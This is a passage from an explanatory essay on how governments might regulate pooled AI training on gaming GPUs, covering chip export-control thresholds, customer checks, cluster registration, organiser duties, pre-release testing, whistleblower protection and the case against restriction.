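Eastland's sources said the text had changed little in the negotiations, so the earlier version that Huizenga (2026) offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is probably a good guide. It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. Signal delay is one option, as are on-site audits and written confirmation from a trusted company that all the chips are accounted for. The text doesn't direct the department to require off-switches or changes to the hardware. The department may keep a record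 of each exported chip's location and user, but it doesn't have to.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this record should be compulsory because a future treaty could use it. Rehman also wants short-notice inspections and points out that the original bill allowed only 180 days for the first requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticisms follow from the wording of the bill.

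The original version of the bill, US Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), covered chips according to their export classification, which would probably have included the RTX 4090. Huizenga's later version excludes gaming cards because it exempts products that manufacturers don't design or market for data centres. It also exempts all chips inside the United States.

A location check would also do little to limit pooled training, because a machine can take part from a place where it is legal. INTELLECT-1 used servers in five countries and did not require smuggled chips.

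### When a gaming card counts as an AI chip

Export controls require a seller to get permission before shipping powerful chips to certain countries. The American rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillion operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. In October 2023 the United States began applying a limit of 4,800 to gaming cards as well as data-centre chips. The RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its fastest:

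330 × 16 = 5,280

The RTX 4090 was therefore over the limit, and Nvidia needed clearance to sell it in China. But the rule used a speed of 330 trillion operations per second, which the card reaches only when it adds up results less precisely than most training runs require. At the usual training precision, its speed is 165 trillion, which would give a TPP of only 2,640.

Nvidia responded with versions for China just under the limit. The RTX 4090 D has about a tenth fewer processing cores than the RTX 4090. The RTX 5090 D runs games about as well as the RTX 5090, but Nvidia cut its AI speed from a TPP of 6,700 to about 4,750. A manufacturer can therefore slow a card's AI work with little effect on games. However, a 30% reduction would make little difference to a pool when the card still has 32 gigabytes of memory.

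Export controls are the most mature hardware measure, and they place no burden on gamers in most countries. They do little about cards already abroad, and nothing about a pool whose members all live in countries where the cards are on general sale.

Congress may tighten the controls through the AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland says is also going into the defence bill. The act aims to stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. In January its sponsor, Brian Mast, said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for playing games on an Xbox, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The RTX 5090 is a Blackwell gaming card, so whether the act covers it will depend on the exact performance limit and any exemptions.

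Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also take account of memory speed and the links between chips in a server, which might target large-scale training more precisely. This makes sense for data-centre chips, but a limit on memory speed would also bring gaming cards closer to counting as AI chips, mainly because they are good at inference. An RTX 3090 has about 7% of an H100's arithmetic speed but 28% of its memory speed.

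Limits on the connections between chips are even less suited to controlling pooled training. Ansari describes a proposal to cap traffic outside an approved group of chips at 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second. INTELLECT-1's servers communicated at half that speed or less. Ansari also cites a warning that progress in distributed training makes it increasingly doubtful that such limits will work in the long run.

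### Asking who the customer is

Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, because they need to bill for them. Customer identification adds checks on who the customer is, who owns the customer's company and what it wants the chips for. Ansari considers this straightforward for a single provider, but no provider sees what a customer rents elsewhere.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes such checks more important. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s (The Vanguard USA gives about 750). If the data centre won't say enough about its customers, the supplier has to treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead.

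National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that under the rule, a foreign data centre may need permission if it starts using its existing chips for a restricted customer. The rule also adds up the capacity of linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says this includes sites with digital links that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. That could describe data centres in a pooled run. The rule is much harder to apply to home PCs, which aren't data centres in any ordinary sense, or to a volunteer project in which nobody is buying computing power.

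Extending the checks to peer-to-peer marketplaces looks feasible if the marketplace does them. Someone who rents out two cards on Vast.ai can't investigate a foreign company's ownership, but the marketplace manages the accounts and payments. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold. The providers wouldn't need to see the customer's data or code.

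If the warning came at 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, an RTX 4090 running at 40% of its peak speed would take about 4.2 million hours to reach it. Renting that much time would cost about $4 million at the May median price. A marketplace could therefore concentrate on a few very large customers and leave students and hobbyists alone. It would also need a way to recognise customers who use several marketplaces, and sharing that information would reduce customers' privacy.

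Providers could also use software that recognises training from a machine's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy in tests with cooperative cloud providers, but says accuracy falls when a run is spread over several providers.

### Registering clusters by speed or memory

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would require registration of hardware above a certain speed or amount of memory. Memory has a practical advantage as a measure because an RTX 4090 always has 24 gigabytes, while its speed depends on how the inspector counts.

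Memory also limits how large a model a cluster can train. At 16 bytes per parameter, the treaty's limit of 1,280 gigabytes is enough for 80 billion parameters. The limit therefore matters most for training methods in which every participant holds the whole model, as in Covenant-72B. In a pipeline, which splits the model across machines, one machine's memory is a poor guide to the model's size, so a registration rule has to consider the machines together.

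A mining farm would be a good candidate for registration because it has one owner, one address and a large electricity contract that inspectors could compare with the declared hardware. The owner would have to complete some paperwork and perhaps receive a visit from an inspector. Ansari rates inspections as possible today but labour-intensive, and notes that no published study has measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms.

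A low limit would be a bigger burden for universities, whose labs may have enough gaming cards to exceed it. Exempting small academic clusters would avoid much of that burden. A home PC with one 24-gigabyte card has less than a fiftieth of the memory at which the treaty would require registration, and lowering the limit enough to include such a PC would mean registering computers in general.

Future chips might enforce limits by counting their operations or by running below full speed without a current licence. Ansari cites an estimate that this technology would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and 4 more years to become sufficiently widespread. It would need new hardware, so it couldn't apply to cards that people already own.

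### Duties on whoever organises the run

A pool may have thousands of contributors, but normally one company or foundation chooses the model, prepares the data and recruits participants. It can be given duties without anyone having to find the contributors' PCs. Before a large run, for instance, the organiser could have to:

- name a person who is legally responsible
- declare the model's size and the planned number of tokens, from which anyone can calculate the training compute
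- test the model for dangerous abilities at intervals during training
- keep a way of pausing the run and tell contributors what they are helping to train

These duties would have little effect on privacy, because contributors could remain anonymous to the government. They would also suit current projects, which already publish most of this information. A small start-up might struggle to pay for testing, so the duties should depend on the size of the training run and the model's abilities.

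Existing laws don't go this far for pools, whose known runs are all below the thresholds for the strictest duties. A draft American law, the FRONTIER Act, would set national minimum safeguards for powerful models while generally allowing states to enforce laws that are at least as protective, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. It too concerns the most capable models. Duties on an organiser would be of little use if a network ever ran without one.

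### Checks before release

A government could also require developers to test a model before anyone publishes its parameters. Sites that host models could ask for the results before listing a large new one. The requirement would apply no matter who owned the cards, so it would cover models trained in a data centre, on a mining farm or on a pool of gaming PCs.

Testing finished models also addresses a weakness of compute thresholds. Ansari lists several common techniques that can make a model more capable without adding much to the training compute that a threshold counts. A test measures what the model can do, however the developer achieved it. But such tests are still imperfect and can miss some of a model's abilities.

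If every participant in a pooled run holds a full copy of the model, testing it only at the end is too late, because many people already have it before its official release. The organiser would have to test earlier versions and be willing to stop the run. In a pipeline, an organiser that assembles the full model can test it before anyone else receives it.

A release rule gives the authorities less influence over an anonymous publisher than over a company with offices and customers.

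### Whistleblowers

People inside a project can report things that no measurement of hardware would show, such as an undeclared run or a failed safety test. The US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would give whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, the bill would also forbid employers from punishing whistleblowers and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The House of Representatives still had to vote on it.

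The bill covers only violations of export controls, so it wouldn't protect someone who reported a dangerous training run on legally owned cards. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious risks from AI, but only at developers above its compute threshold. A law for pooled training would have to protect contractors and volunteers too, since a small project may have very few employees. It would cost hardware owners nothing and could start working quickly, but it would depend on someone knowing about the problem and being willing to report it.

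### Preparing for models to spread

Preparation is the only measure that works even if every attempt at control fails. If AI makes it easier to find security holes in software, for example, companies can use the best models to find and fix them first. If it helps people design dangerous biological material, suppliers can screen orders for synthetic DNA. Governments and companies would pay most of the cost, and card owners wouldn't have to do anything.

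The thousandfold gap in compute between pooled runs and the largest known ones gives defenders some time to study dangerous abilities in leading models before pools can reproduce them. If algorithms became three times more efficient each year, pools of the present size could match the abilities of today's leading models in a little over six years. At a 60-fold yearly gain, the highest estimate Barnett cites, it would take less than two years. Growth in the pools would shorten both periods.

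Kryś and colleagues call for more research on this kind of resilience. They also say governments may not need to intervene at all if decentralised AI stays well behind the frontier and good enough defences are available.

### The case for leaving pools alone

Supporters of decentralised training want to keep a few companies from controlling AI, and Kryś and colleagues think cheap models under collective ownership might help. Such a model wouldn't have to be the best to be a useful alternative if a company raised its prices or refused to serve a country. Pooling could also let universities combine small clusters to study training itself, which they can't do with a commercial model they can only use over the internet.

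The evidence for these benefits is thin so far. Wider ownership of hardware doesn't automatically give more people the power to decide what a model learns or who profits from it. Pluralis kept control of its run even though other people supplied many of the machines, and on Bittensor the size of a participant's deposit strongly predicted their earnings.

Training on private data that stays with its owner may be a more distinctive benefit. Kryś and colleagues mention conversations, data from cars and security-camera recordings, which owners are reluctant to give to AI companies. Training on such data could produce models better suited to local needs. But the updates an owner sends to the network can reveal traces of that data, so the owner may need further protection. Keeping a recording on the owner's computer also doesn't mean that the people in it agreed to its use. And a network that checks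 updates against data it has assigned, as Gauntlet does, would need another way to check updates based on records it can't see.

The case for restricting today's pools is weak when judged by marginal risk, the test that Kryś and colleagues recommend, which counts only the harm a model adds to what people could already do. Safety advocates fear that pools will put dangerous abilities beyond anyone's control, but Meta has offered Llama 3.1 405B for download since 2024, and that model was trained with about 80 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Strict limits on gaming cards would therefore burden gamers, researchers and small companies for a very small gain in safety.

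Regulators would have good reason to impose stricter duties on organisers, even those running small pools, if large companies stopped releasing open models or if post-training on a pool gave an existing open model a dangerous new ability.

A test of marginal risk compares each new model only with the last free one, so a long series of releases can pass, each slightly more dangerous than the one before, while the total risk grows considerably. Regulators would therefore also need a fixed standard, such as whether existing defences could cope with a model's abilities if anyone could use it.
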